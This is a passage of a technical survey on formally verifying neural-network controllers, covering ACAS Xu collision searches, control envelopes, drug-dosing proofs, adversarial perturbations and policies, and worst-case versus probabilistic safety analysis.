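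Part of the excess comes from treating the state and the command as unrelated. Suppose the plant moves by $x_{t+1} = x_t + u_t$ and the controller commands $u_t = -x_t/2$. Each step halves $x$, so a system that starts between −1 and 1 is within 0.001 of zero after ten steps. A verifier that bounds the command separately finds $u$ between −0.5 and 0.5 and adds the two ranges, which puts the next $x$ between −1.5 and 1.5. Its range grows by half at every step and reaches ±57.7 after ten, which wrongly suggests that the system is unstable.

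Rotation causes a different kind of overestimate, called wrapping error. If a square turns by 45 degrees, the smallest upright box around it has sides $\sqrt{2}$ times as long. After eight such turns the real square is back in its original position, but a verifier that draws a new box after each turn ends up with one whose sides are 16 times as long.

Verifiers reduce the first error by carrying expressions in terms of the starting state through the network and the plant together, much as ReluVal does within one network. They reduce the second by using shapes that can rotate. They can also split a set into pieces and follow each piece separately, which takes more computation.

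### How far forward verifiers reached in 2026

Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, compared their new verifier, CLIPPER, with five others on 12 problems from a 2025 competition in closed-loop verification. The specifications appear to hold for eight of the problems. The table compares CLIPPER on those eight with CORA, the strongest of the other tools:

| System | State variables | Steps (simulated time) | Hidden units | CLIPPER | CORA |
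|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 50 (5 s) | 100 | 0.5 s | 60.4 s |
| Cart steadied by a rotating weight | 4 | 20 (20 s) | 300 | 0.7 s | 2.0 s |
| Simple car model | 4 | 50 (10 s) | 500 | 79.1 s | 13.3 s |
| Orientation of a rigid body | 6 | 30 (3 s) | 192 | 3.5 s | Inconclusive |
| Robot navigation, standard network | 4 | 30 (6 s) | 128 | 865.1 s | 265.1 s |
| Robot navigation, robust network | 4 | 30 (6 s) | 128 | 105.5 s | 7.4 s |
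| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 (5 s) | 192 | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 (40 s) | 512 | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |

None of the other four tools settled the last two problems either. On the simple car model, one older tool took about 66 minutes and another about four and a half hours, so progress has been fast. Akinwande and colleagues think CORA is faster than CLIPPER on the car and the robot because those systems rotate the reachable set, while CLIPPER reports every set as an axis-aligned box. The "robust" robot network, trained against adversarial inputs, was much easier to verify than the standard one.

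CLIPPER's developers ran this comparison themselves, though they used the other tools' own competition settings where they could. They also replaced each continuous motion with a sequence of discrete jumps, and warn that results for continuous motion may differ.

The starting regions are small. In the car problem, the region fixes the initial position to within 0.05 units in each direction and the heading to within 0.01 radians, so the proof covers an adversary who can choose only among nearly identical starts. Being able to choose any ACAS Xu encounter would give the adversary far more options. Such an encounter can also last over 150 decisions, with the controller switching between networks.

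Camera images make the task even harder. For one emergency braking controller, an earlier method could chain at most three control steps. It divided the possible distances and speeds into 10,000 cells and left 3,868 of them undecided.

### Searching backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, started from collisions and worked backwards to see whether any encounter could lead to one, instead of following every possible encounter forwards.

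Their assumptions favour the system. The sensors are perfect, the intruder flies straight at constant speed, and the ownship keeps its own speed constant and turns exactly as advised, without delay. The adversary can choose how the encounter begins but cannot react afterwards. A real system would also face sensor noise, slow pilots and intruders that manoeuvre, so it should at least be safe under these easier conditions.

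The search begins with a small set of collision states in which the last advisory was, say, strong left. For a fixed advisory the equations of motion are linear, so Bak and Tran can run them backward one second and compute exactly which states lead into the collision set. The network would have given a different advisory in many of these states, so the program divides them into cells, runs the network on each cell, and keeps only the cells where the network advises strong left. It does this for each of the five possible earlier advisories, since each selects a different network, and then goes back another second.

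If no cells remain, the system cannot reach that set of collisions. If the search gets back to a cell where the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, it has found a complete encounter that ends in a collision.

One run of the network normally can't determine the advisory for a whole cell, because the advisory may change within it. Bak and Tran therefore changed the system so that it rounds every state to a representative point of its cell before running the network. This quantized system gives one advisory per cell, like a large lookup table. The method can handle a network of any size or type because it only has to run the network. However, a proof about the quantized system does not apply to the original one. A collision in the quantized system may also occur in the original, so they check by replaying the encounter without rounding. If the original system avoids the collision, they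 make the cells smaller and search again.

For the full range of speeds, they divided the collision states into

$$4 \times 11 \times 12 \times 240 \times 5 \times 2 = 1{,}267{,}200$$

partitions. The factors are the numbers of position squares, ownship speed ranges, intruder speed ranges, headings, previous advisories and altitude cases. In one altitude case the aircraft stay at the same altitude throughout, and in the other they steadily lose vertical separation.

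### Collisions in the original networks

The search usually found a collision in the original, unrounded system within a minute. Reluplex had proved several properties of the networks in this system, and those proofs remain valid, but they don't rule out these collisions.

In one collision, the ownship is slow, and the aircraft collide even though the system orders a turn as soon as the intruder comes within range. Bak and Tran suggest extending the range so that the turn starts earlier, or adding a "do not turn" advisory. A longer range may not be necessary, because the existing one leaves enough time for a better sequence of advisories. Even if the intruder flies head-on at 1,200 feet per second and the ownship at only 100, they take about 47 seconds to meet, and a strong turn moves the ownship 500 feet sideways in about 14 seconds.

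Another collision is more worrying because the system causes it. The intruder approaches from behind while the ownship is moving away from the intruder's path. The system then orders a turn that takes the ownship back into that path. Developers who judge a system by its total collisions in simulated encounters could miss this, because the system may prevent many collisions while causing a few.

In a third case, which lasts 159 seconds, the advisory changes from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision. At that moment the measured angle to the intruder jumps from $-\pi$ to $\pi$, although the intruder has barely moved. Bak and Tran consider this jump a likely cause.

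Many of the collisions involved a slow ownship and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran next restricted the ownship's speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. With smaller cells, they proved the quantized system safe in about 32 minutes by checking 3.7 million cases. That range starts at about 680 miles per hour, which rules out nearly all drones. Between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, the quantized system was safe only when the aircraft stayed at the same altitude, and when they did not, the search found a collision in the original system at an ownship speed of 964.1 feet per second.

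They also proved the quantized system safe for one slower pair of speeds, 200 feet per second for the ownship and 185 for the intruder. The proof took about a minute. An earlier proof at the same speeds, for a simpler system with smaller networks, took 227 processor-hours.

The proofs have a gap because the method checks for collisions only once a second. Two aircraft flying head-on, each at 1,000 feet per second, can cross the 1,000-foot-wide danger zone in half a second, between two checks. Bak and Tran say that enlarging the sets would close the gap. The gap does not affect the collisions they found, because those occur at the moments they checked.

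They also tested how well random simulation finds such cases. For each altitude case, they ran 100 batches of 1.5 million encounters, choosing speeds and angles uniformly under the same ideal assumptions. Batches averaged 17.07 collisions when the aircraft stayed at the same altitude but only 0.07 when the altitude difference was shrinking, so about 93% of batches in the second case would be expected to contain none. An engineer who ran one such batch would probably conclude that the system was safe.

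Random simulation also missed the less obvious collisions. In 150 million encounters at the same altitude, it found no collision with an ownship faster than 452.3 feet per second, while the backward search found one at 881.6 feet per second.

### Deriving the property from a safe envelope

The backward search gives up what makes input-output properties convenient, which is that engineers can check the network without simulating the plant. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, keep this advantage by choosing the property differently. Their method, VerSAILLE, starts from a control envelope, a rule that lists the permitted commands in each state. Someone first proves from the plant's equations that any controller that follows the rule stays in an invariant set $I$ without collisions. The network then has to satisfy

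$$s \in I \;\Rightarrow\; f(s) \in A(s),$$

where $A(s)$ is the set of commands that the envelope permits in state $s$. This is an ordinary input-output property, and it implies safety for unlimited time. The system starts in $I$, the network picks a permitted command, and every permitted command keeps the system in $I$ until the next decision.

Their running example is a car that approaches another car travelling at constant speed. Let the gap be $g$ metres and the closing speed $v$, and suppose the rear car can brake at up to 5 m/s² and decides once a second. A suitable invariant is that the gap exceeds the braking distance, $g > v^2/10$. An acceleration $a$ is permitted if the same will be true a second later:

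$$g - v - \tfrac{1}{2}a \;>\; \frac{(v + a)^2}{10}.$$

With a gap of 50 metres and a closing speed of 20 m/s, the braking distance is 40 metres, so the car is still safe. If it keeps its speed for another second, the gap shrinks to 30 metres and the car can no longer stop in time. To satisfy the inequality, it must brake at about 2.4 m/s² or more. With a gap of 100 metres, the car may even accelerate gently. The network can therefore learn to save fuel or give a smooth ride, as long as it stays within these limits.

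An envelope also determines how large the input region should be, which was a problem for the ACAS Xu properties. The region is the invariant set, and the acceptable outputs follow from how the plant moves, so nobody has to guess a range to check, such as 1,500 to 1,800 feet.

These conditions contain squares and products, but most verifiers accept only linear conditions. Teuber and colleagues wrote an algorithm, Mosaic, that encloses each curve between straight lines and passes the resulting linear problems to an existing verifier. Because the lines are approximate, some of the verifier's counterexamples may be false. But a ReLU network is exactly linear around each counterexample, so Mosaic can check the original condition there with only a few variables. It also groups the cases by input region. For Teuber and colleagues' collision avoidance problem, a simple expansion could have produced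 up to 39 trillion separate queries, while Mosaic needed about 19,000.

Teuber and colleagues tested the method on prototype networks for vertical collision avoidance, which are separate from the 45 networks for horizontal avoidance. Each prototype has 270 ReLU units and chooses among nine advisories, such as climbing at 1,500 feet per minute or more. Jeannin and colleagues had already proved an envelope safe for this problem. Teuber and colleagues analysed eight networks for intruders in level flight, with 6 to 40 seconds until a possible collision.

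The two networks used after the advisories "do not climb" and "do not descend" passed, with proofs that took 21 and 17 minutes. The other six failed, and listing all their unsafe regions took between 3.7 and 5.5 hours per network. In one example, the previous advisory is to climb, and the network reverses it to a descent. Six seconds later, the aircraft has an avoidable near mid-air collision with another aircraft.

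The two successful proofs, like the earlier envelope proof, leave out the advisory "clear of conflict", so they do not show that the networks issue alerts when they should. When Teuber and colleagues allowed the intruder to climb or descend, they found counterexamples for these two networks as well.

A network that fails such a property is not always dangerous. An envelope may forbid safe commands because its author chose a simple rule that was easy to prove. Engineers then have to replay the counterexample, as Bak and Tran did, to see whether it leads to a collision. The method also requires an envelope, and building one takes considerable mathematical work for many systems.

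### Drug doses without a time limit

A drug controller shows how simple the derived property can be. *Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to choose doses of vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys if its blood concentration gets too high. Every 12 hours, the network receives the patient's drug concentration, temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight, and chooses the next dose.

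After a dose, the concentration in their model rises to a peak and then falls. The height of the peak is proportional to the dose, so a dose $D$ adds at most $kD$, where $k$ depends on the patient. If $c$ is the current concentration and $C$ the safe limit, the network has to satisfy

$$c + k\,f(c) \le C \quad \text{for every } c \text{ from } 0 \text{ to } C,$$

whatever the other four inputs are within their clinical ranges. If the limit is 40 units and the patient is at 30, for example, the next dose may add at most 10.

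This is enough indefinitely, provided each dose peaks before the next one is given. By then the concentration from all earlier doses is falling, so their total cannot rise above $c$ again, and the new dose adds no more than the remaining margin. The same argument applies to every later dose. Sirman and colleagues checked it in the proof assistant Rocq, which verifies each step of a proof. The condition on the network is linear in the dose, so they could give it to the verifier Marabou through the specification language Vehicle.

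As written, their theorem includes only drug from the controller's own doses, so after the first decision the total omits any drug that was in the blood at the start. The same argument would cover this initial drug if it were already past its peak and the network received the full measured concentration.

The plant model is a more serious weakness. It assumes the patient swallows the drug, but hospitals normally give vancomycin into a vein for severe infections because the gut absorbs very little of it. Sirman and colleagues present the model as a simplification. They trained the network on 50 synthetic patients and did not evaluate how well it treats infections. Proving the property wouldn't rule out poor treatment, because a network that gave almost no drug would also satisfy it.

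The guarantee also assumes that the measured concentration is correct. If a sensor can read up to 3 units too low, engineers have to lower the limit in the property by 3 units.

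## An adversary who acts at every step

The intruder in Bak and Tran's search flies straight, so its pilot makes every choice before the encounter begins. A hostile pilot could instead watch the ownship turn and follow it, and an attacker with a transmitter could send a different false position every second. A threat model that covers these opponents has to let the adversary choose a new action each time the controller makes a decision.

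Let $e_t$ be the error that the adversary adds to the reading at step $t$, and $d_t$ its disturbance of the plant. The system then moves by

$$s_{t+1} = p(s_t,\, f(s_t + e_t),\, d_t), \qquad e_t \in E,\; d_t \in D.$$

The term $d_t$ represents an intruder's manoeuvres, and $e_t$ represents falsified measurements. The adversary wins if the system ever reaches a collision. The sets $E$ and $D$ limit the size of each move, but the outcome can also depend on the information each side has when it moves.

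### Why the order of moves matters

Suppose two aircraft at the same altitude are about to meet, and each pilot must either climb or descend. The aircraft collide if both pilots choose the same direction. The intruder's pilot wants a collision, and the ownship's pilot wants to avoid one.

| What the pilots know | Result |
|---|---|
| The intruder sees the ownship's choice before choosing | The intruder copies it, and they always collide |
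| The ownship sees the intruder's choice before choosing | The ownship does the opposite, and they never collide |
| Neither sees the other's choice, and the ownship picks at random | They collide half the time |

The aircraft can do the same things in every row. An ownship that commits first needs one choice $u$ that is safe against every adversary choice $d$ ($\exists u\, \forall d$), while one that moves second needs only a safe answer to each $d$ ($\forall d\, \exists u$), which is easier to satisfy.

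The random choice helps only while the intruder cannot predict it. If a network has no randomness, anyone with its weights can compute its command from the reading, so an adversary who knows the network is always in the position of the intruder who sees the ownship's choice. If nothing else in the encounter is random, this adversary gains nothing by waiting and reacting, because it can work out the whole encounter in advance. A verifier that covers every sequence of disturbances also covers every adversary who reacts.

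### An intruder that manoeuvres

Pilots can choose the same direction without hostile intent. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany although TCAS had given both crews instructions. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021), in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, therefore treat ownship and intruder as independent players. They model the encounter in differential game logic, a formal language for games in which the players' choices alternate with continuous motion, and check their proofs with the theorem prover KeYmaera X.

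The game concerns vertical advisories such as "climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more". Each round starts with an advisory that passes a mathematical test of safety. The ownship's pilot then chooses a vertical acceleration of at most $a_{max}$ and must keep it for the rest of the round. The intruder chooses a vertical acceleration of at most $c$ and may change it any number of times. This order of moves suits ACAS X, which tracks an intruder's position and velocity but not its acceleration, so the ownship cannot rely on reacting to a change.

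The ownship wins by accelerating hard enough to outdo anything the intruder might try. If an advisory calls for an acceleration of $a_{lo}$, the pilot uses $a_{lo} + c$. Even an intruder that follows at full strength then falls behind at a rate of at least $a_{lo}$, so the strategy works whenever

$$a_{max} \ge a_{lo} + c.$$

The US aviation regulator assumes that pilots respond to an ordinary advisory with an acceleration of at least $g/4$, or about 8 ft/s². Suppose the intruder can accelerate vertically at up to $g/8$, both aircraft start level at the same altitude, and the ownship must climb 25 feet per second faster than the intruder. If the ownship's pilot accelerates at $3g/8$, the aircraft are 100 feet apart vertically after about 5.6 seconds, however the intruder manoeuvres. At a closing speed of 1,000 feet per second, the advisory has to come while the intruder is still about 6,100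 feet away. If the pilot accelerated at only the standard $g/4$ and the intruder climbed at $g/8$, the ownship would be 62 feet above the intruder after the same 5.6 seconds, and the two would have a near mid-air collision.

Cleaveland and colleagues prove that a pilot who chooses well can stay safe, but their guarantee doesn't cover a pilot who follows the advisory more gently. The simplest version of the game also limits acceleration but not climb rate, and in its winning strategy the aircraft keeps accelerating upwards at $c$ even after it reaches the advised rate. If $c$ is $g/8$, ten seconds of this would add about 2,400 feet per minute to the climb rate, which is more than many drones can manage.

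In another version, the intruder controls how fast the horizontal gap closes, from zero to a stated maximum. It is not allowed to turn around and chase the ownship, so even this intruder is not fully hostile.

The most realistic version doesn't require each advisory to be safe forever, because a system that met this requirement would have to warn pilots early and often, and they might start to ignore it. An advisory has to be safe only for a short time, as long as a later one can keep the aircraft apart from then on. The later advisory may reverse the first, so the proof also needs an upper limit on the ownship's acceleration. This limit is usually $g/2$ and must exceed $a_{lo} + 2c$, so with $a_{lo} = g/4$, the intruder's acceleration must stay below $g/8$. The proof therefore doesn't cover an intruder whose pilot follows an ordinary advisory by accelerating at $g/4$.

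A threat model for collision avoidance has to limit how manoeuvrable the intruder can be. If the intruder can out-accelerate the ownship in every direction, it can copy each manoeuvre and use its spare acceleration to close the gap. Given enough time, it will catch the ownship whatever the collision avoidance system advises.

These theorems concern ACAS X advisory logic and do not cover the 45 neural networks, which give horizontal advisories. They also do not show that the ACAS X table issues only advisories that pass the test. Checking the table directly would require considering at least half a trillion cases, which Cleaveland and colleagues call infeasible. Engineers could use the test as a control envelope for a network that gives vertical advisories, as Teuber and colleagues did with an earlier envelope for intruders that do not react.

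### Opponents who win by behaviour alone

An opponent that acts only in the world can also beat a network by behaving in ways the network rarely met in training. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues showed this in *Adversarial Policies* (2020), using simulated games between two humanoid robots. The victim networks had learned by playing against copies of themselves. The researchers then kept these networks fixed and trained new opponents that could move only their own bodies to play against them.

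In one game, the victim has to run past its opponent to a finish line. An ordinary opponent stopped the victim in 47% of games. The adversarial opponent never stood up, but it stopped the victim in 86%. It writhed on the ground, and the victim fell over. When the experimenters hid the opponent's position, the victim nearly always beat the adversarial opponent but did worse against ordinary ones. The adversarial opponent had therefore won mainly by affecting what the victim observed, even though every observation was true.

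Stronger networks have the same weakness. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023) reports win rates above 97% against KataGo, a leading Go program, at settings where KataGo plays better than any human. The adversary plays poor Go by normal standards. It lures KataGo into building a ring of stones, then surrounds the ring, and KataGo does not respond until it is too late. Human experts have learned to do this without computer help. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024) tested three defences, including repeated training against new attackers and a different network architecture. Some stopped the known attacks, but none withstood an adversary newly trained against the defended program.

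Local robustness doesn't protect against this attacker, who leaves the observations unaltered. Tests against ordinary opponents don't help much either. A closed-loop proof would cover the attacker provided $D$ contains every manoeuvre the intruder can perform, since any learned strategy is a sequence of those manoeuvres, but the reachable set would be much larger than for an intruder that flies straight.

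### False readings at every step

An attacker who falsifies readings may be able to keep each error small and still do great damage over time. Suppose one false reading moves a system by 1 unit, after which it swings to −0.9, then 0.81, and so on. If the attacker times the sign of each new error to match the swing, the effects add up to

$$1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 10.$$

When the errors have random signs, their effects partly cancel, and the typical deviation is only about 2.3. The latest 20 errors would all push the same way by chance about once in 500,000 tries, so random simulation is a poor way to find the worst case.

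In *Verification of Neural Network Control Policy Under Persistent Adversarial Perturbation*, Wang, Weng and Daniel (2019) demonstrated this on a network that balances a pole on a moving cart. The attacker could falsify the pole's measured angle by up to 0.07 degrees at every step. In a million steps of random errors, the pole never leaned more than 0.073 degrees. Errors timed to the system's natural swing made it lean six times as far, to 0.44 degrees, within 50 seconds.

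Their proof method looks for an invariant set that holds up under these errors. It uses an ordinary network verifier together with robust control theory, the branch of control engineering that deals with bounded uncertainty. Suppose a simple plant moves by $x_{t+1} = x_t/2 + u_t$, starts at zero, and has readings that can be wrong by up to 1. The argument then goes as follows:

- The verifier proves that any reading between −2 and 2 gives a command between −0.5 and 0.5.
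- With commands that small, $x$ can never exceed $0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + \dots = 1$ in either direction.
- A false reading differs from $x$ by at most 1, so it lies between −2 and 2, as the verifier assumed.

The first reading is within the assumed range, and whenever one reading is within it, the next is too, so the bounds hold at every step. If the final range had been wider than the assumed one, the program would have enlarged the assumed range and repeated the calculation. The pole on a real cart falls over without control, so the method first separates out a linear part of the network's response that stabilises the cart and pole, and treats the remainder as the command to be bounded.

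On the cart-pole problem, the method proved that errors of up to about 0.074 degrees can never tilt the pole by more than 0.7 degrees. A traditional method, which bounds how steeply the network's output can change, could not handle errors above 0.014 degrees. These results are for a linear approximation of the cart and pole, though the newer method can allow for a bounded modelling error. It also does not need the network's output to change smoothly, which would be useful for a controller such as ACAS Xu that jumps between advisories. But the geometry of an aircraft encounter is far from linear, so the allowance for modelling error might have to be very large.

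### Verification under state uncertainty

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability handles nonlinear systems more directly. It assigns each state a value that is positive if the controller can avoid failure against the worst disturbance, and computes these values backwards from the final time. At each instant the controller picks the best command, and the adversary then picks the worst disturbance for that command. This standard form of the game assumes the controller knows the true state.

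False readings break that assumption. As Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, explain, designing the best controller then becomes a different game, because the controller has to act without knowing which state it is in. They leave that game for later work and verify a controller that already exists. Once the controller $\pi$ is fixed, its commands follow from the readings, so only the adversary has choices left to make. The system's motion becomes

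$$\dot{x} = f(x,\, \pi(x + e),\, d),$$

where $f$ now stands for the laws of motion, and the computation looks for the worst $e$ and $d$ in each state.

Finding the worst error exactly may be too hard for a controller that is a neural network. In that case, Lin and colleagues use a network verifier to bound the commands the network could give for any allowed error around the true state. The method is sound, but the bounds may include commands the network would never give, so it may label some safe states unsafe. They apply the method to a rover's navigation network and to an aircraft that taxies along a centreline using a network that estimates its position from camera images.

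Letting the adversary choose a new error at every instant may also give it too much power. The error in a real camera system often changes slowly, while the worst case in the proof may require it to jump from one extreme to the other. The proof also usually involves computing over a grid of states, so the amount of computation rises steeply with each extra state variable.

Avoiding failure is a minimum requirement, and engineers may also want to limit how much a disturbance degrades performance. Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak (2026), in *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training*, prove guarantees of this kind. Let $z_k$ be the tracking error or another measure of poor performance at step $k$. One typical guarantee has the form

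$$\sum_k \|z_k\|^2 \;\le\; \gamma^2 \sum_k \|d_k\|^2 + V(x_0),$$

where $V(x_0)$ depends only on the starting state. A smaller $\gamma$ means that the adversary gets less damage for the same total disturbance. The state must also stay within a certified region for as long as the disturbances stay within their bounds.

The method trains the controller and the function $V$ together. It searches for states and disturbances that violate the guarantee, trains on those counterexamples, and then verifies the result with α,β-CROWN. The proof also allows for a part of the plant that is not modelled exactly, as long as its effect is bounded.

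The certified regions were up to 78 times larger by volume than those from a method based on matrix inequalities, which replaces each nonlinear function with a looser quadratic bound. A factor of 78 makes the region about nine times wider in each direction with two state variables, and about three times wider with four. Junnarkar and colleagues derived the baseline themselves, so the figure may not hold against the best competing method.

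### When no decision rule is best

Verifying a fixed controller is easier than finding the best one, because under false readings a best controller may not exist. Suppose an attacker can make an intruder on the left look like one on the right, or the reverse, and only a turn away from the intruder is safe:

| Decision rule | Safe when the intruder is on the left? | Safe when it is on the right? |
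|---|---|---|
| Turn away from the measured position | Never | Never |
| Always turn right | Always | Never |
| Always turn left | Never | Always |
| Toss a coin | Half the time | Half the time |

Turning away from the measured position works perfectly without an attacker but always fails against one who swaps the readings. No rule does at least as well as every other rule in both situations, so none is optimal.

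*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) studies this adversary in reinforcement learning, where a controller learns from rewards. In the paper's state-adversarial decision process, when the true state is $s$, the adversary may show the controller any state $\hat{s}$ from a set $B(s)$. The controller chooses its action based on $\hat{s}$, but the plant's next state depends on that action and the true state $s$. In a three-state example, the policy that is optimal without an attack earns nothing under attack, while choosing actions at random still earns some reward.

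If the policy $\pi$ is fixed, the worst adversary can be computed. The expected reward $V(s)$ under attack satisfies

$$V(s) = \min_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} \sum_a \pi(a \mid \hat{s}) \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s, a)\,\bigl[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\bigr],$$

where $p(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads to $s'$, $R$ is the reward, and $\gamma$ here is a factor that discounts later rewards. Solving this exactly is practical only for small systems. Zhang and colleagues also prove that the attacker can do only limited damage if the probabilities of the controller's actions barely change within $B(s)$. The bound is very loose. With $\gamma = 0.99$, it is informative only if those probabilities shift by no more than about 1%. A controller that always picks the best score shifts by 100% whenever its decision changes.

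The bound still suggests a training method, which is to penalise the network for changing its actions when the reading changes slightly. Zhang and colleagues tried this on simulated walking robots:

| Robot | Ordinary training, no attack | Ordinary training, strongest attack | With penalty, no attack | With penalty, strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,168 | 734 | 3,523 | 1,403 |
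| Walker2d | 4,620 | 914 | 4,912 | 2,468 |
| Humanoid | 5,271 | 884 | 6,624 | 6,074 |

A weak attack can make a controller look more robust than it is. On Walker2d, an older attack barely affected the ordinary network, which still scored 4,589, but a new attack by Zhang and colleagues reduced the score to 914. A still stronger attack might also lower the scores in the last column. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) points out that the earlier work gave no explicit algorithm for solving the game, and proposes alternately training the controller and a learned adversary.

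### A budget for the whole episode

In Zhang and colleagues' model, the attacker's limits are the same at every step. A real attacker might prefer to stay quiet for most of an encounter and strike at the decisions that matter. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, therefore limit the total over an episode:

$$\sqrt{\|e_1\|^2 + \|e_2\|^2 + \dots + \|e_T\|^2} \;\le\; B.$$

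Suppose an episode has 100 decisions and $B = 1$. Spread evenly, this budget allows an error of 0.1 at each step. A verifier might prove that no single decision changes for errors up to 0.1, yet the attacker can use the whole budget on four errors of 0.5. In the video game Pong, an attacker would naturally do this when the ball is close to the paddle. The proofs for single inputs are correct, but their radius is too small for this attacker. If the engineer raises the radius to 1, the proof may fail at some unimportant step, and then it no longer guarantees anything about the total score.

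Kumar and colleagues instead prove a bound on the total score, without requiring every decision to stay the same. Their method, policy smoothing, adds random noise to each observation before the network receives it. For a single input, an existing theorem shows that a small attack cannot shift the results far, because it only moves the centre of the noise. In an episode, the attacker can observe the effects of earlier noise and choose the next error accordingly. The combined distribution of the noisy observations is then no longer a shifted copy of the original, so the proof for a single input no longer applies.

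They repair it with a new theorem. If the controller succeeds with probability $p$ without an attack, and the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, then under any attack within the budget it succeeds with probability at least

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{B}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The attacker's ability to adapt does not appear in the formula. In the worst case, an attacker who adapts does no better than one who spends the entire budget on the first observation.

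With $B = \sigma$, a success rate of 95% can fall to 74%, and with $B = 2\sigma$ to 36%. For collision avoidance, the failure rate matters more. If the system fails once in a million encounters without an attack, the theorem with $B = \sigma$ guarantees only that it fails at most about 87 times in a million under attack. Kumar and colleagues show that the loss is this large in some environments, so any better guarantee would have to use facts about the particular system.

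The theorem also depends on the order of moves, since it assumes that the controller draws its noise after the attacker has chosen the error. An attacker who could predict the noise could cancel it, so the random number generator has to stay secret. Proofs over an input region don't require this secrecy.

In tests on a cart-pole task and one round of Pong, which lasts about 100 steps, the guaranteed average score was higher than the score an unprotected network achieved under an actual attack. Kumar and colleagues found that the guarantees did not scale to the length of a full game. The formula suggests a reason. Over 150 decisions, about as many as in a long ACAS Xu encounter, a total of $B = \sigma$ allows an average error of only about $0.08\sigma$ per decision. An attacker who can cause an error of size $\sigma$ at every decision needs a total of about $12\sigma$, against which the theorem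 guarantees practically nothing.

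## Worst case or probable case

The adversaries in the last section pick the worst available error or manoeuvre at every moment, but few aircraft ever meet such an opponent. Collision avoidance more often fails because of sensor noise, an encounter nobody planned for, or human confusion. In the Überlingen collision, one crew followed the air traffic controller instead of TCAS. Nobody was trying to cause a collision, so treating such causes as an opponent is a modelling choice. Aviation engineers have traditionally instead estimated how often each kind of encounter occurs and calculated how much the system lowers the overall risk of collision.

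### The case for assuming the worst

A worst-case proof needs no probabilities. An engineer who proves a property for every intruder speed up to 1,200 feet per second doesn't have to know how many aircraft fly at 900. This is useful because traffic changes. Frequencies recorded before delivery drones became common are a poor guide to an airspace full of them, but a proof still holds if it covers the drones' speeds and climb rates.

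The same proof covers attacks and accidents, because a bearing error of 3 degrees affects the network the same way whether a hostile transmitter or a badly mounted antenna caused it.

Worst-case analysis also finds failures that sampling misses. Bak and Tran's backward search found collisions at speeds where 150 million random encounters had produced none. Even if 1.5 million random encounters contain no failure, an engineer can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 2 in a million fail, and that assumes the simulated encounters occur in realistic proportions.

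### The case against

On the opposing side, *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (Sydney Katz et al., 2021) objects that reachability analysis shows whether a collision is reachable but not how likely it is, so one extremely improbable collision is enough for the whole system to be judged unsafe.

In their model of pilots, a pilot who receives a climb or descend advisory accelerates in the wrong direction with a probability of 20% in any given second. In the worst case, the pilot does so every second, and no advisory can help. The chance of 20 wrong responses in a row is about one in 95 trillion, yet a yes-or-no analysis would classify the system as unsafe. Every other collision avoidance system would get the same result, including one that fails in a tenth of all encounters, so the analysis can't be used to choose between them.

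If engineers leave wrong pilot responses out of the allowed disturbances, the proof may succeed, but only because they have decided that a mistake real pilots make is too rare to count. Unlike an intruder's top speed, which physics limits, any limit that doesn't come from physics rests on a similar judgement. Assuming that "the pilot responds within five seconds", for example, rules out slower responses as improbable without saying how improbable they are. The claim that worst-case analysis needs no probabilities is therefore only partly right.

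If a list of counterexamples does not include frequencies, engineers also cannot tell which to fix first. Fixing a failure that occurs only in an implausible situation may cause extra alerts in ordinary flight.

### Encounter models and risk ratios

An encounter model is a program that generates realistic pairs of flight paths. Engineers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory built such models for American airspace, using probabilities taken from radar recordings of flights. The program first samples general conditions, such as altitude and type of airspace, then each aircraft's speed, and then its turns and climbs from one moment to the next. If air traffic control is handling both aircraft, their manoeuvres are related, so the model has to sample them jointly.

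A simulator then runs each encounter twice, with and without the collision avoidance system, and counts the near mid-air collisions. Dividing one count by the other gives the risk ratio:

$$\text{risk ratio} = \frac{\text{near mid-air collisions with the system}}{\text{near mid-air collisions without it}}.$$

A ratio of 0.1 means that the system removes 90% of the risk. The ratio can hide where the remaining risk comes from, however. Suppose 3,000 of 1.5 million simulated encounters end in a near mid-air collision when neither aircraft has a system. The following figures are invented:

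| | No system | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions the system fails to prevent | 3,000 | 150 | 90 |
| Collisions the system causes | 0 | 60 | 100 |
| Total | 3,000 | 210 | 190 |
| Risk ratio | 1 | 0.070 | 0.063 |

Version B has the better ratio, although it causes two-thirds more collisions in encounters that would otherwise have ended safely. If encounters occur in these proportions, B is still the better choice because fewer people die. But a passenger on one of the 100 flights would have been safer with no system, and a regulator may reasonably want to know about those flights. Engineers can report the two kinds of collision separately without running more simulations, because the simulator has already recorded both.

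The proportion of random encounters that fail doesn't matter when an attacker can choose the encounter. With version A, about one random encounter in 7,000 ends in a near mid-air collision. An attacker with a copy of the system can simulate 7,000 encounters on a laptop, find one that fails, and fly it. A pilot who intends to collide would also have hit an aircraft without the system, so the risk ratio against this pilot is 1, meaning the system gives no protection.

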